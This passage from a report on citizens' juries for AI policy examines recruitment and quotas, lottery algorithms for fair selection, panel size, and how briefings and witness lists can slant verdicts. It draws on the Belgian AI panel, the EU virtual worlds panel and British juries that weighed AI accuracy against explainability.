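| University | 9 | 15% | 19% | −4 |
| Other higher education | 19 | 32% | 22% | +10 |
| Upper secondary school | 19 | 32% | 31% | +1 |
| Lower secondary school | 8 | 13% | 15% | −2 |
| Primary school | 2 | 3% | 5% | −2 |
| No schooling completed | 0 | 0% | 2% | −2 |
| Something else | 3 | 5% | 5% | 0 |

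University graduates got slightly fewer seats than planned, but people with other higher education got 19 when the target implied 13. People with any higher education had 47 percent of the seats against a target of 41 percent, while those who had not gone beyond lower secondary school had 17 percent against a target of 22 percent. Each of these last two gaps amounts to about three people, a respectable result for a panel of 60.

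The address list was a weaker point. It came from Infobel, a data company, and covered three million of the country's more than 11 million residents. Anyone missing from it could not be invited.

### Why quotas don't remove self-selection

A Swiss assembly on AI shows what a stratified draw can correct, because its organisers recorded people's traits at each stage. In 2025 the EPFL AI Center, at a technical university in Lausanne, wrote to 7,000 residents of French-speaking Switzerland, asking them to fill in a questionnaire about AI and say whether they would attend the assembly for four days (*Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Of the 734 who answered, 177 were willing and available, and the organisers drew 40 of them.

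Of the people who answered the questionnaire, 44 percent had a university-level education. The share was 49 percent among the volunteers, and the draw lowered it to 37.5 percent in the final group. People who placed themselves on the political right made up 11 percent of respondents, 7 percent of volunteers and 8 percent of the final group. That 8 percent was three people, so a single refusal would have changed the figure by almost three points. The respondents weren't a cross-section of the population either. The organisers suspect that the technical subject put some people off answering.

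The Swiss organisers could adjust for education and politics because they had asked about them. A quota has no effect on an unmeasured trait unless it correlates with a measured one. Suppose a fifth of the public is keen on AI, and 15 percent of them accept an invitation, compared with 5 percent of everyone else. The overall response rate is then 7 percent, close to the Belgian figure, and 43 percent of the volunteers are keen on AI. If the keen volunteers are spread evenly across ages and levels of education, a perfectly stratified panel of 60 will contain about 26 of them, instead of the 12 that would match their share of the public.

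Before they started, the Belgian members rated their interest in AI at 4.2 out of 5 on average. This is consistent with the worry that people who agree to take part are more interested in AI than the general public, but it doesn't prove it, because the organisers didn't ask the public the same question. The members' interest didn't amount to approval, since they rated their trust in AI at only 2.6 out of 5 at the start.

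Differences in free time and trust in the authorities can distort a panel in the same way. *Nonparticipation in democratic assemblies* notes that people with less spare time, lower status or weaker political interest are less likely to attend assemblies that are open to everyone. Inviting them personally through a lottery reduces this imbalance, but they can still decline. Someone who thinks ministries never listen has little reason to answer a ministry's letter, and a panel without such people may find it easier to recommend a new regulator.

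In 2023 the Austrian federal government held nine one-day assemblies on the lessons of the pandemic and invited 14,999 people. Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues (2024), in *Representative Personalities?*, measured a trait that organisers hardly ever measure: the participants' locus of control, meaning how far they believed that their own actions determine what happens to them. Participants scored higher than a broader sample of Austrians, so people who feel powerless were underrepresented. A quota on age or education would not have revealed this.

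### What it costs to reach reluctant people

Pay is the most direct remedy. The 60 Belgian members each received 320 euros after taking part in the whole process, or 19,200 euros in total. That is about 53 euros a day, which probably didn't replace the wages of someone who gave up weekend shifts. In *Participation in the Good Council*, Haselmayer (2025) found that among people in an Austrian assembly on wealth, money mattered most to the unemployed, to those less interested in politics and to those who knew less about the subject. Appeals to civic duty or curiosity tend to miss these people. This is a single and rather unusual case, but it suggests that cutting the fee is a bad way to save money.

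The Belgian organisers also arranged professional childcare for children under 12, and hotel rooms for members who lived more than 100 kilometres from Brussels. These costs rise with the number of people who need the help. Such support helps recruitment most if the invitation mentions it, because a parent who assumes there is no childcare will throw the letter away.

Rewording the letter costs almost nothing. Bechtold and colleagues sent each recipient one of three versions at random. The standard version asked for people's ideas and solutions, another asked for their experiences, and the third stressed that the assembly needed different personal views, including those of people rarely heard. The third version attracted the most applicants and reduced, but didn't close, the gap in locus of control.

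Knocking on doors can reach people who never open official mail, but it is slow. If a recruiter needs half an hour per address, including travel and return visits, 16,200 addresses would take 8,100 hours. Organisers can therefore use it only for a small part of the sample, such as 500 addresses in districts where few people replied, which would take 250 hours. Recruiters may also pressure people into agreeing, and those people may then not turn up.

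Quotas on attitudes deal with self-selection most directly. Organisers could ask volunteers how much they trust AI and fill the seats so that the jurors' answers match the population's. Setting the quotas requires a good population survey, but people who refuse to join panels often refuse surveys too. Volunteers can also misstate their views to improve their chances of selection. The choice of attitudes is contentious, since a quota on fear of AI might produce a different panel from one on trust in government. For a jury on frontier AI, quotas on general concern about AI and on political leaning would be a reasonable compromise, provided the organisers publish both before the draw.

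A legal duty to serve, like that of trial jurors, would prevent most refusals. But a parliament would have to compel people to spend several days on a panel whose advice is not binding, and some would not speak during the sessions.

### Giving every volunteer a fair chance

Quotas set how many seats each group gets, but not which volunteers fill them. Suppose six people volunteer for a panel of two, and the only quotas are one seat for graduates and one for non-graduates. Ana, Beth, Carla and Dan have degrees, while Eva and Finn don't. An organiser who always picked Ana for the graduates' seat would meet the quota, but Beth, Carla and Dan would have no chance. The four graduates share one seat, so their chances add up to 100 percent and the lowest can't be higher than 25 percent. Drawing one of them at random gives each exactly 25 percent. Eva and Finn would each have a 50 percent chance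 in a random draw because only two people are competing for their seat.

Adding a second quota of one woman and one man leaves only four possible panels: Finn with Ana, Finn with Beth, Finn with Carla, and Eva with Dan. An organiser who fills the seats one at a time might toss a coin between Eva and Finn, then draw a partner from those who fit the quotas. Ana, Beth and Carla would each have about a 17 percent chance of being chosen. Making the four panels equally likely raises the lowest chance to 25 percent. No lottery can do better, because the four graduates still share one seat.

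Real pools contain hundreds of volunteers, and each panel must meet several quotas, so nobody can list all the possible panels. Older computer programs filled the seats one by one and could leave some volunteers with almost no chance of being chosen. Flanigan and colleagues wrote an algorithm, LEXIMIN, that works out everyone's chances before it draws a panel. It starts with a few panels that satisfy the quotas and assigns them probabilities that make the lowest individual chance as high as possible. Then it looks for another valid panel that would raise that chance further, and repeats this until no panel helps. Next it raises the second-lowest chance in the same way, and so on.

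LEXIMIN, a program for drawing panels by lot, was compared with an older program on data from ten real panels. For one panel, 321 people had volunteered for 30 seats, so the average chance of being chosen was 9.3 percent. The older program gave the unluckiest volunteer no more than a 0.03 percent chance, while LEXIMIN gave everyone at least 4.7 percent. Under the older program, volunteers with several traits common in the pool had the lowest chances.

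The method can also make the draw visible. For a panel in Michigan, the organisers turned the computed lottery into a numbered list of 1,000 panels and picked one live with lottery machines. Volunteers could check beforehand how many of the 1,000 panels included them, so someone on 47 panels knew they had a 4.7 percent chance of being chosen.

Raising the lowest chance can leave one person with a very high chance, which gives others a reason to lie. With the fairest lottery in the example, Finn gets a seat 75 percent of the time because he is the only man without a degree. If Dan hid his degree, he and Finn would compete for the same seat, and the fairest lottery would give each of them 50 percent. That is twice Dan's chance if he told the truth. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) describes an alternative, Minimax, that keeps the highest chance as low as possible.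 In the example, this brings back the coin toss between Eva and Finn. Nobody's chance exceeds 50 percent, but Ana, Beth and Carla fall back to 17 percent.

Another weakness is that quotas on single traits don't protect combinations of them. A panel can have the right number of women and of young people but too few young women (*Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*, 2020). In *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026), de Azevedo and Gölz propose making every panel that meets the quotas equally likely. In effect, the organiser draws panels at random until one meets the quotas. Doing this literally would take far too long, so their algorithm uses a shortcut. It handled 78 of 86 real selection problems, and its panels tended to have more diverse combinations of traits than LEXIMIN's. Volunteers' chances of selection were less equal than under LEXIMIN, though still more equal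 than under the older program. LEXIMIN is the better choice for a commissioner who mainly fears excluding some volunteers, but the newer method is easier to explain to a suspicious public.

### Replacing people who drop out

A balanced panel can become unbalanced if members drop out before it meets. Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025), in *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, examined 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada. Dropout rates were higher among young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people with less permanent housing and those with the least education, groups that are also the hardest to recruit.

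Organisers keep alternates on standby in case jurors drop out, often by drawing a second panel with the same quotas. Using the same quotas ignores differences in dropout rates between groups. Suppose that 8 of 40 jurors left school early and each has a 25 percent chance of dropping out, while the other 32 each have a 5 percent chance. The organiser should expect to lose two early school leavers and one or two others, but five alternates drawn with the same quotas would include only one early school leaver.

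Assos and colleagues estimate each juror's chance of dropping out from the records of earlier panels. Their program then simulates 300 sets of dropouts and picks the alternates who, on average, bring the panel closest to its quotas. In tests on three American panels, a group of alternates half the size of the panel did as well as having every remaining volunteer on standby, assuming the estimated chances were correct. When the researchers replayed the actual dropouts, no method did best every time. In two of the three cases, a version that treated all jurors as equally likely to drop out did better than the version that used the estimates. The records were patchy, and organisers who want to use the method should begin by recording the same traits for every panel.

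All 60 members of the Belgian panel came to the first session, after phone calls and online information meetings, and three dropped out later. Alternates wouldn't have helped much, because a substitute who joined in March would have missed the evidence from February.

### How much a larger panel buys

Adding jurors reduces chance error. If the public is evenly divided on a proposal, the share in favour in a simple random sample of *n* people will be within 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*) of the public's share in 95 out of 100 samples. This 95 percent margin of error is about 20 percentage points for 24 people, 13 for 60 and 8 for 150. Halving it takes four times as many people.

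Most panels are small. Spada and Peixoto (2025) report in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies* that the median panel in the OECD's database has 40 participants, and three quarters have fewer than 78. Robert Dahl, the political scientist who first suggested such bodies, imagined about a thousand members, which would give a margin of error of 3 percentage points.

These margins matter most when opinion is closely divided. Suppose that 55 percent of the public wants a regulator to approve every frontier model before its release. A random panel of 25 will start with a majority against the rule about 31 percent of the time. That falls to about 22 percent for a panel of 61 and 11 percent for a panel of 151. If 70 percent of the public favours the rule, a panel of 25 will start with a majority against it only about 2 percent of the time.

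Quotas reduce this error only slightly. Even if 70 percent of men and 30 percent of women favoured a rule, fixing the numbers of men and women on a panel of 60 would cut the margin of error only from 12.7 to 11.6 points. Men and women probably differ less than that on most questions about AI, so the gain would be smaller. The margin of error also doesn't account for self-selection. If people who are keen on AI volunteer three times as readily as others, a panel of 1,000 will over-represent them as much as a panel of 60.

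A minister can't conclude from a vote of 14 to 11 that the public wants the rule. Even if deliberation changed nobody's mind, a randomly selected jury could vote this way when the public is clearly against the rule.

### Opinion and considered judgement

The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that a panel stops representing the public's preferences once its members have changed their opinions. James Fishkin, the inventor of the deliberative poll, and other defenders of citizens' juries reply that jurors are supposed to change their minds, so their final vote can't measure what the public thinks now. It is meant to show what people would think if they had the time and evidence to consider the question.

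The reply is right about the purpose of a jury. Few people have a settled view on who should bear the burden of proof before a company releases a frontier model, and a poll of 1,000 people would give a precise measure only of their first reactions. But a claim about what the public would conclude after deliberating is harder to check than one about what it thinks now. A commissioner who makes that claim has to assume that a different panel, given the same evidence, would have reached the same conclusion. Spada and Peixoto compare a jury to a single treatment group in a clinical trial. Jurors influence one another, so 60 votes aren't 60 independent opinions, and one talkative juror or poor facilitator can affect them all.

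Spada and Peixoto prefer other justifications for panels, such as their ability to keep organised minorities from dominating a decision. That argument suits frontier AI well, because neither a developer nor a campaign group can choose who sits on a jury drawn by lot, even if the jury is too small to represent the country. The wider public might still not accept such a panel.

A commissioner can test the stronger claim. In *The Good Council*, Disslbacher and Windisch (2025) compared members of the Austrian wealth assembly with volunteers who had not won a seat and with a sample of the population. Comparing the unselected volunteers with the population sample shows how self-selection affects opinions, and comparing them with the members shows what deliberation adds. The commissioner can also give the same remit to several panels at once, as Dienel did with his planning cells. Five panels of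 24 cost far more than one, but if four of them independently recommend that developers prove a model safe before release, the result is much less likely to be due to who happened to be selected.

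## Briefing the jury and choosing its witnesses

Even a perfectly representative panel can reach a predictable verdict if it hears only one side. Most jurors arrive knowing little about the subject, so whoever writes the briefing and invites the witnesses supplies most of their facts. Organisers can influence a jury without lying, by deciding who speaks first, how much time each danger gets, and which witnesses to leave out.

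### Who checks the evidence

An oversight group should exist before anyone starts writing the briefing. It approves the briefing and the witness list, and it should include people who want different verdicts. For a jury on frontier AI, that could mean someone who wants developers to need a licence and someone who thinks new rules would do more harm than good. If both accept the list, jurors have a reason to trust it. A group of moderates is a weaker safeguard, because they may not notice that an argument is missing if none of them holds it. The commissioner's staff can attend to answer questions, but they shouldn't vote because they may have a policy to defend.

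The briefing book should be short enough to read in an evening. It should separate the facts that all sides accept from the claims they dispute, and let each side make its case in its own words. If the sides can't agree on how to describe something, the book can include each side's description. It also has to explain the option of doing nothing, including its drawbacks.

Each camp should choose its own witnesses, because an organiser who picks for both sides can match a gifted speaker with a dull one. The camps get equal time and take turns going first. They should also question each other in front of the jurors, since a rival expert will spot flaws in an argument that the jurors would miss.

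After the first session, jurors have a better idea of what they don't know, so organisers should keep some time free for witnesses the jurors request. Few jurors can name a specialist, but they can ask for a kind of witness, such as someone who has investigated an AI accident. The oversight group can then offer them two or three names.

Every witness should declare employers, shares, grants and consulting fees from the past five years or so, along with any public position on the question. A facilitator can read out a summary before the testimony so that jurors know what to probe. A declared interest doesn't disqualify a witness.

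Experts should answer jurors' questions in writing, so that every juror can read the answers and anyone can check them later. Only a dozen or so people hear an answer given aloud in a small group. A written answer can also go out with a comment from a witness who disagrees. If a panel asks 150 questions and each takes half an hour to answer, ten experts would each need seven and a half hours between two sessions.

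### A witness list for frontier AI

Experts disagree about how likely frontier AI is to cause a catastrophe and about what governments should do, and a witness's answer to one question doesn't settle the other.

| View of the risk | Wants new duties on developers now | Opposes new duties now |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe is a serious risk in the near future | Developers should have to show that a model is safe before they release it | National rules would slow careful developers and help careless ones abroad |
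| A catastrophe is remote | The law should tackle present harms, such as fraud, and the power of a few companies | Existing law is enough, and new duties would shield big companies from small competitors |

An organiser who invites one worried expert and one unworried expert covers only two of these four positions. Jurors might never learn that someone can fear the technology and still oppose the bill, or think the fears are exaggerated and still support it.

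Giving opposing witnesses equal time isn't always fair. Specialists largely agree on how developers train a model, so one good teacher is enough, and adding a dissenter would make the facts look more doubtful than they are. But they disagree about the size of the risk from AI, and two witnesses can't represent the range of opinion. The organisers could send fifty specialists the same short form and show the jurors all the answers. Each specialist would estimate the risk (or explain why they won't), give the best evidence for their answer, and say what would change their mind. The oversight group would have to agree on the fifty names, because people who work on AI safety will answer differently from people who build business software.

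Many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that sell them. Without their testimony, jurors would learn little about how companies test their models. But their employers have a stake in the jury's recommendations, so they shouldn't brief jurors as neutral teachers. They should appear as witnesses for their company, describing what it does and answering questions from an independent tester. Former employees also have inside knowledge, but may still own shares, have signed a confidentiality agreement or hold a grudge. Academics and campaigners aren't automatically independent either, since a university laboratory may rely on a company's grants or computers, and a charity may have donors with strong views about AI.

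A jury that sits for four days of six hours and spends half its time on evidence can hear twelve witnesses for an hour each. Two could explain how models work and how people test them, and four could argue the positions in the table. Two could come from developers, one from a regulator and one from a group that the rules would affect, such as hospital staff. The jurors could choose the last two themselves. The organisers should pay the independent witnesses to prepare, because a company's witness will have paid time and colleagues to help.

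### The Belgian panel

The Belgian government's 2024 AI panel departed from these rules, partly for defensible reasons. Its 60 members met in Brussels over three weekends between 24 February and 21 April. The foreign ministry and the three firms it had hired asked the members how AI should develop in Europe, what risks and opportunities it brings, and what European players should focus on over the next five years. The organisers wanted visions rather than recommendations because they feared that advice on technical details would soon be obsolete.

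The organisers also left out how AI works. According to the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union, they reasoned that the members' expertise was "social and human, not technological". The panel began with hands-on demonstrations of 15 applications in fields such as health, defence and the media. The organisers argued that a formal presentation of AI and its challenges would have imposed a framework on the discussion. They wanted to start from what members thought and felt, and have the experts respond to that.

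The next morning, experts answered the members' questions about what AI is, and in the afternoon the members identified the themes they would discuss. The general introduction to AI and the European Union's AI Act came four weeks later, at the start of the second weekend. Members then discussed what would be desirable or undesirable under each theme. On the third weekend, they heard experts' comments on their draft and finished the text.

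FPS Foreign Affairs, the ministry in charge, claims that experts were always available to explain AI in detail. The two accounts are compatible, because the ministry's examples are how AI affects defence, healthcare and employment, and what the AI Act contains. Members could learn about all of these without learning how AI is built.

An afternoon of demonstrations can steer a discussion, just as the organisers rightly thought an opening lecture could. People who try out 15 working products will tend to think of AI as a set of useful tools, and 15 cases in which AI had failed would have given them a different starting point. The members concluded that citizens need to understand AI as a system, including where its data comes from and how developers train it, but the organisers had kept that explanation out of the programme.

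This omission would do more damage in a jury on frontier AI. Jurors who don't know that a model acquires its abilities in training, rather than from engineers writing them in line by line, may assume that a company can check a model for dangers the way an electrician checks the wiring in a house. They would then struggle to see why people argue about testing.

### Microsoft's several roles

Seven people sat on the Belgian panel's oversight committee, which met four times. One worked for Microsoft, and four others came from the Belgian representation to the EU, the foreign ministry, a Brussels parliament and the European Commission. The committee had to promote the panel in Belgium and Europe as well as oversee it, which gave its members a reason not to find fault with it.

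Two more Microsoft employees are among the 35 guest speakers and experts thanked in the organisers' report. The organisers also tried out Microsoft software to transcribe and summarise some of the discussions. According to *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (Petit and Oleart, 2026), the members' reading and viewing list included books by Microsoft's president and the head of its AI division. The list also had science fiction such as *Black Mirror* and *Blade Runner 2049*. The organisers' report lists none of the 35 experts as representing a trade union, a digital rights group or an environmental organisation.

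Neither account shows that Microsoft's staff influenced the text. A company that sells AI is a legitimate witness, but it shouldn't also help supervise the process in which it gives evidence. The members proposed a better rule for how governments should work with experts, who they wrote must be "advisory, neutral, independent and public". They also wrote that politicians should limit lobbyists' influence through maximum transparency. The organisers published the affiliations of nearly all their experts but no declarations of interest.

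### What the members wrote

The panel's nine messages cover work, education, economic power, research, the environment, deepfakes, Europe's place in the world, global agreements and human control over AI. Although the organisers had asked for visions, members added specific "avenues to explore". They wanted the AI Act to treat deepfakes as high risk and the EU to be able to force companies to withdraw AI systems that they misuse or that break European rules. They proposed assessing uses of AI for their environmental cost and social value, with financial penalties for suppliers whose systems fail. They said a person should bear final responsibility for decisions in war, and called for much more investment in European AI.

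The thin briefing is most visible in the message on economic power. The members called monopolies unsustainable and named OpenAI as one of the few companies where power and knowledge are concentrated. They suggested a universal basic income and a tax on profits from AI, but admitted that they hadn't fully developed their vision and proposed a separate panel on the subject. One member said that they naturally had little to say about a subject they were less informed about.

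### Learning or steering?

The organisers gave members the same questionnaire at the start and end of the panel. A score of 5 means complete agreement or trust, and 1 means the opposite.

| Statement or question | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| I trust artificial intelligence | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| AI threatens employment | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| AI has many useful applications | 4.9 | 5.0 |
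| Trust in the European institutions | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Citizens drawn by lot can develop a vision on complex issues | 3.8 | 4.4 |

One explanation is that members learned something. They may have arrived with fears from films and headlines, then seen what the systems could do and found out that Europe had already agreed a law to control them. The other is that they were steered. They spent three weekends with people who mostly use, sell or promote AI, and may have adopted their outlook.

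Some of the scores are evidence against the crudest form of steering. Members' trust in the European institutions fell slightly, so they didn't just come to trust everyone involved more, and they criticised AI companies in their text. But the demonstrations can't have taught them that AI is useful, because almost all of them already believed that. Their trust in AI and their level of worry did change, and a one-sided witness list could easily affect both.

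The average employment score of 1.5 is hard to reconcile with what the same people wrote. An average that low means that about half the respondents or more chose 1, which signified complete disagreement that AI is a threat to employment. Yet they wrote of a risk of rising unemployment and a threat to many professions, and they cited an estimate that 7 percent of jobs would disappear. They may have expected new jobs to replace the old ones, or the published figure may be wrong. The score is therefore not safe to quote as evidence of what informed citizens think about AI and work.

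The organisers concluded that the figures "clearly confirm the transformative nature" of citizen panels, but a before-and-after survey can't confirm this because it doesn't show what would have happened without the panel. Members also read the news and may have used chatbots at home between February and April. They may have given friendlier answers to organisers who had looked after them well. But the three dropouts can't explain the rise in trust. Even if all 60 members answered the first questionnaire and those three gave the lowest score, the other 57 would have started at an average of about 2.7. The organisers didn't publish the number of respondents or the spread of their answers.

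The organisers could have formed a control group at little cost by sending the same two questionnaires to some of the 1,110 volunteers who didn't get a seat. Researchers made a similar comparison between members and unselected volunteers in the Austrian wealth assembly.

Even a control group would not show whether members changed their views because they learned facts or because the choice of witnesses steered them, since everyone who attended was exposed to both. Separating the two effects requires a second panel, drawn from the same pool of volunteers and given the same basic facts and hours but different witnesses. If trust rose equally in both panels, the choice of witnesses would be an unlikely cause. If it rose only in the panel with more industry speakers, steering would be the better explanation. A short knowledge test would also help, because members who changed their minds without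 learning any facts must have responded to something else.

### The virtual worlds panel

In 2023 the European Commission held a larger panel on virtual worlds, three-dimensional digital environments that people often enter with a headset. It sought 150 people from all 27 member states, a third of them aged 16 to 25, and 140 attended at least one of the three weekends. The Commission asked what vision, principles and actions "should guide the development of desirable and fair virtual worlds". This question covered how to develop virtual worlds but not whether to, so a member who thought the technology wasted energy or public money had to go beyond it to say so.

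The briefing book, the European Commission's *European Citizens Panel virtual worlds* (2023), makes the same assumption. Its first example of a benefit is trying on clothes online before buying them, and it forecasts that the market will grow from about €36 billion in 2021 to almost €900 billion by 2030. It also warns of addiction, crime, child abuse and the power of a few large companies, but it presents these as problems to manage and has no section on whether Europe should support the technology at all.

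*European Citizens' Panel on Virtual Worlds* (2023), the European Commission's final report, describes how the organisers chose their experts. A steering committee of Commission officials and contractors picked five outsiders for a "Knowledge Committee", looking for a range of expertise, an ability to explain different views and trade-offs, and diversity in gender, nationality and affiliation. The sixth member was the head of the Commission unit responsible for the subject. The criteria are good, but a committee could meet all of them without including a critic of the technology.

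Apart from this committee and the ceremonial speeches, the programme lists ten appearances by Commission experts and eight by outside speakers. The outside speakers included Renault and Accenture, but also a citizens' rights organisation and a consortium of investigative journalists. However, Petit and Oleart report that the organisers played a three-minute promotional film about Renault's use of virtual worlds without pointing out that it was one-sided or offering a critical view.

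Members sent in more than 150 written questions. Experts answered 30 of them in writing between the first and second sessions and addressed the rest in person. At the end of the first weekend, a troupe of comedians responded to members' questions alongside the experts. During the last working-group session of the third weekend, as the groups finalised their recommendations, one member still had to ask what the metaverse was.

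The panel produced 23 recommendations. Petit and Oleart found only one that mentioned penalties for companies and only one that mentioned binding legislation, a demand that manufacturers make repairable or recyclable equipment. They undercounted the binding measures. Another recommendation calls for new regulations requiring companies to use a standard way of asking for consent to collect data, and describes it as mandatory. A third would use legislation to restrict access to the European market for countries that don't respect EU labour law.

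The question's influence shows more clearly in a recommendation to subsidise the development of virtual worlds, which the members did not justify. Nobody had asked them to consider whether virtual worlds deserved public money. The European Commission later listed the subsidy recommendation among the five that its July 2023 plan for virtual worlds addressed. The five did not include the mandatory consent system or the rule on repairable equipment, and the plan couldn't have imposed either because it was non-legislative. *Virtual worlds for everyone*, an account of the panel, describes the plan as "largely inspired" by the 23 recommendations, which overstates their influence.

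### The charge of citizenwashing

Perle Petit and Alvaro Oleart, two researchers in Brussels, attended every session of both panels and spoke to organisers, facilitators and members. They conclude that both panels were citizenwashing because they lent democratic legitimacy to policies that large technology companies had already shaped by lobbying.

They argue first that both sets of organisers presented the technology's arrival as inevitable and as a race in which Europe had to keep up with other powers. Members could discuss how to develop the technology but not whether to.

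In their view, the process then kept members within that frame. The organisers split the discussion into separate themes and asked members for desirable and undesirable futures, which made it harder to discuss who owns the technology and who profits from it. In the Belgian panel, a moderator cut off a member who remarked that speakers on AI in warfare kept mentioning Ukraine but not Israel's use of AI against Palestinians. An expert later briefly acknowledged the point.

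Petit and Oleart's most damaging evidence is their report that the organisers changed the selection of speakers for the last Belgian weekend. The organisers were concerned about how critical the members had been in the early sessions and wanted to "re-balance" this. Yet by Petit and Oleart's account, no speaker had attacked AI directly. If that is right, the organisers were trying to offset the members' opinions rather than correct one-sided evidence. That is incompatible with a fair briefing and with the organisers' stated principle that the citizens should set the direction. Petit and Oleart don't name the speakers who were added or dropped, and the organisers' report doesn't mention the change, so its effect is impossible to judge.

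The argument is weakest on what the panel produced. Petit and Oleart write that the Belgian text pays little attention to ethical, social and environmental implications, but three of its nine messages deal with the environment, deepfakes and human control. The members also attacked monopolies, which is odd for a panel that supposedly served big technology companies. The Belgian Presidency itself pointed out the gap between the members' concerns and the AI Act in its press release on the report, *Citizens’ panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics* (2024). Organisers who only wanted praise for the Act would have had little reason to publicise that gap.

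This publicity carried little political risk for the government, however, because EU negotiators had settled the Act in December 2023, two months before the panel met. To counter monopolies, the members proposed helping several European companies grow, which suited the Presidency's aim of making European industry more competitive. The text contains real criticism of the companies, but also an investment programme that the organisers could welcome.

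The evidence supports a charge of slanted briefing better than one of citizenwashing, which by Petit and Oleart's definition also requires that the authorities ruled out any serious use of the result. The panel could not influence the AI Act, but the EU's strategic agenda for 2024 to 2029, which the organisers hoped it would inspire, was still open. Petit and Oleart's evidence is also limited because it rests on their own interpretation of what they saw, and in the Belgian panel they could follow only the French-speaking groups. They object to panels that shut out unions, parties and campaign groups rather than to all citizens' panels, so inviting those groups as witnesses would meet much of their objection.

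### How to recognise a slanted briefing

An observer can check for most kinds of slant without attending the sessions, if the organisers publish their programme, briefing book and answers. The signs are the same whether a panel opens with a sales demonstration or with a film about human extinction:

- The briefing book has no serious case for doing nothing, or for doing without the technology.
- An organisation with a stake in the verdict helps to oversee the process.
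- Jurors see what a technology can do well before anyone explains how it fails, or the reverse.
- Witnesses from one camp have the last word before the jurors start drafting.
- The organisers changed the witness list after hearing the jurors' opinions and didn't publish a reason.
- Friendly questions received written answers, while awkward ones received a brief reply in the room or none.
- Recommendations repeat phrases from the briefing book, and the jurors give no reasons for them.
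- The organisers present a shift towards their own policy as proof that the panel worked.

Any one of these can result from haste or a small budget. A more direct test is to send the briefing book and the witness list to the strongest critics on each side before the first session and ask whether their case is fairly represented. If they say it isn't and the organisers refuse to change anything, the jurors should receive the critics' objections along with the book.

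## Whether lay jurors can judge technical questions about AI

Judging a technical question involves four tasks, and jurors can be good at one and bad at another. Suppose a company claims that its AI system diagnoses strokes with 95 percent accuracy. Jurors have to understand the claim. If experts disagree about whether to trust the figure, jurors have to weigh their views. They also have to notice any value judgment built into the measurement, such as treating a missed stroke and a false alarm as equally serious. Finally, they have to set a rule, such as how accurate a system must be before a hospital may rely on it.

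Panels on AI have produced useful evidence about value choices and rules, but the better studies of how well jurors understand the issues and how they treat experts come from other fields.

### Two British juries on explaining AI decisions

In early 2019, two juries of 18 people, one in Coventry and one in Manchester, each spent five days considering whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that makes the decisions less accurate. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and a patient safety research centre in Manchester jointly commissioned the juries. The ICO wanted help with guidance it was writing. Both juries had the same programme, witnesses and facilitators, so researchers could compare the results.

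According to *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021), the organisers recruited jurors by advertising, mainly on a job website, rather than by sending random invitations. They chose 36 of the 451 applicants to match England's population in age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment. They also used a quota on attitudes, which few panels do. As in an earlier national survey of adults, 64 percent of the jurors were uncomfortable with letting automated systems take more decisions without a human. Each juror received £500 plus £25 for expenses.

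On the first two days, one expert explained the trade-off between accuracy and explanation, and another explained the law. Two more argued for opposite sides. The jurors then considered four situations: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and choosing offenders for a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecution. For each they chose between three imaginary systems. With system A, people could trace the reasoning from start to finish. With system B, they would know which factors mattered but not how, and system C offered no explanation. The ICO's *Project explAIn Interim report* (2019) gives the accuracy levels, and van der Veer and colleagues give the votes:

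| Scenario | A: 75% accurate, full explanation | B: 85% accurate, partial explanation | C: 95% accurate, no explanation | Jurors who called an explanation very or fairly important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 | 10 |
| Kidney matching | 1 | 2 | 33 | 13 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 | 24 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 | 26 |

In the kidney scenario, 13 jurors thought an explanation was important, but only three would give up any accuracy to get one. A poll limited to whether explanations matter would not have shown this difference.

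In both health scenarios, most jurors cared more about getting a correct decision than knowing how the system had reached it. One compared a kidney match to a lottery win, where "you just need to know that you won". Jurors cared less about accuracy in recruitment because they doubted that a job has one best candidate, and they thought an explanation could help rejected applicants do better next time. In criminal justice, they wanted explanations as a check on bias and as a basis for talking to the offender. Some doubted that AI could predict reoffending at all.

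When the jurors answered general questions on the last day, none wanted an explanation in every context, and only one wanted AI decisions explained where a human wouldn't normally explain theirs. These answers fit the jurors' votes, which weren't simply for or against AI. The same 36 people gave the opaque system 33 votes in one scenario and eight in another.

### What could have tilted the votes

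The organisers invented the accuracy figures and, to keep the choice simple, used the same ones in all four scenarios. Some specialists reject the choice itself because they think highly accurate systems can be explained, though with more difficulty. The ICO acknowledges this and concedes that the juries may have heard too much about accuracy and too little about how systems fail in unfamiliar conditions. If a hospital can have both 95 percent accuracy and an explanation, the jurors' votes for system C are not a reason to give up the explanation.

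The wording may also have favoured accuracy. In 1,000 cases system A makes 250 mistakes and system C makes 50, so jurors who think about the whole group will see that C spares 200 people a wrong diagnosis. They may choose differently if they imagine being one of the 50 who still get a wrong diagnosis, with no explanation. People from industry raised this point when the regulator showed them the results.

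Van der Veer and colleagues add that in the health scenarios jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity, but in the other two they heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts rather than job applicants or offenders. This difference in witnesses could explain part of the gap between health and the other fields.

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey whose participants faced a similar trade-off without witnesses or discussion, after researchers had tested whether they understood the definitions. They too put accuracy first, so the juries' preference for it probably wasn't just due to the witnesses they heard. But the researchers had also told participants that more accurate systems are often less explainable, so both studies rest on this assumption, which specialists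 dispute. The survey also raises the question of whether juries are worth their cost, because if a questionnaire finds the same priority, the five days of deliberation mainly added the jurors' reasons.

The two juries voted similarly in three scenarios but not in recruitment. Manchester's 18 jurors split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose system B. If jurors had voted independently, a difference this large in support for system B would arise by chance only about 2 percent of the time, though it is less surprising given that four scenarios were compared. Discussion before the vote probably swayed at least one of the juries. A regulator can rely more on the health result than on the recruitment result, which might have been different in a third city.

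### Understanding a claim

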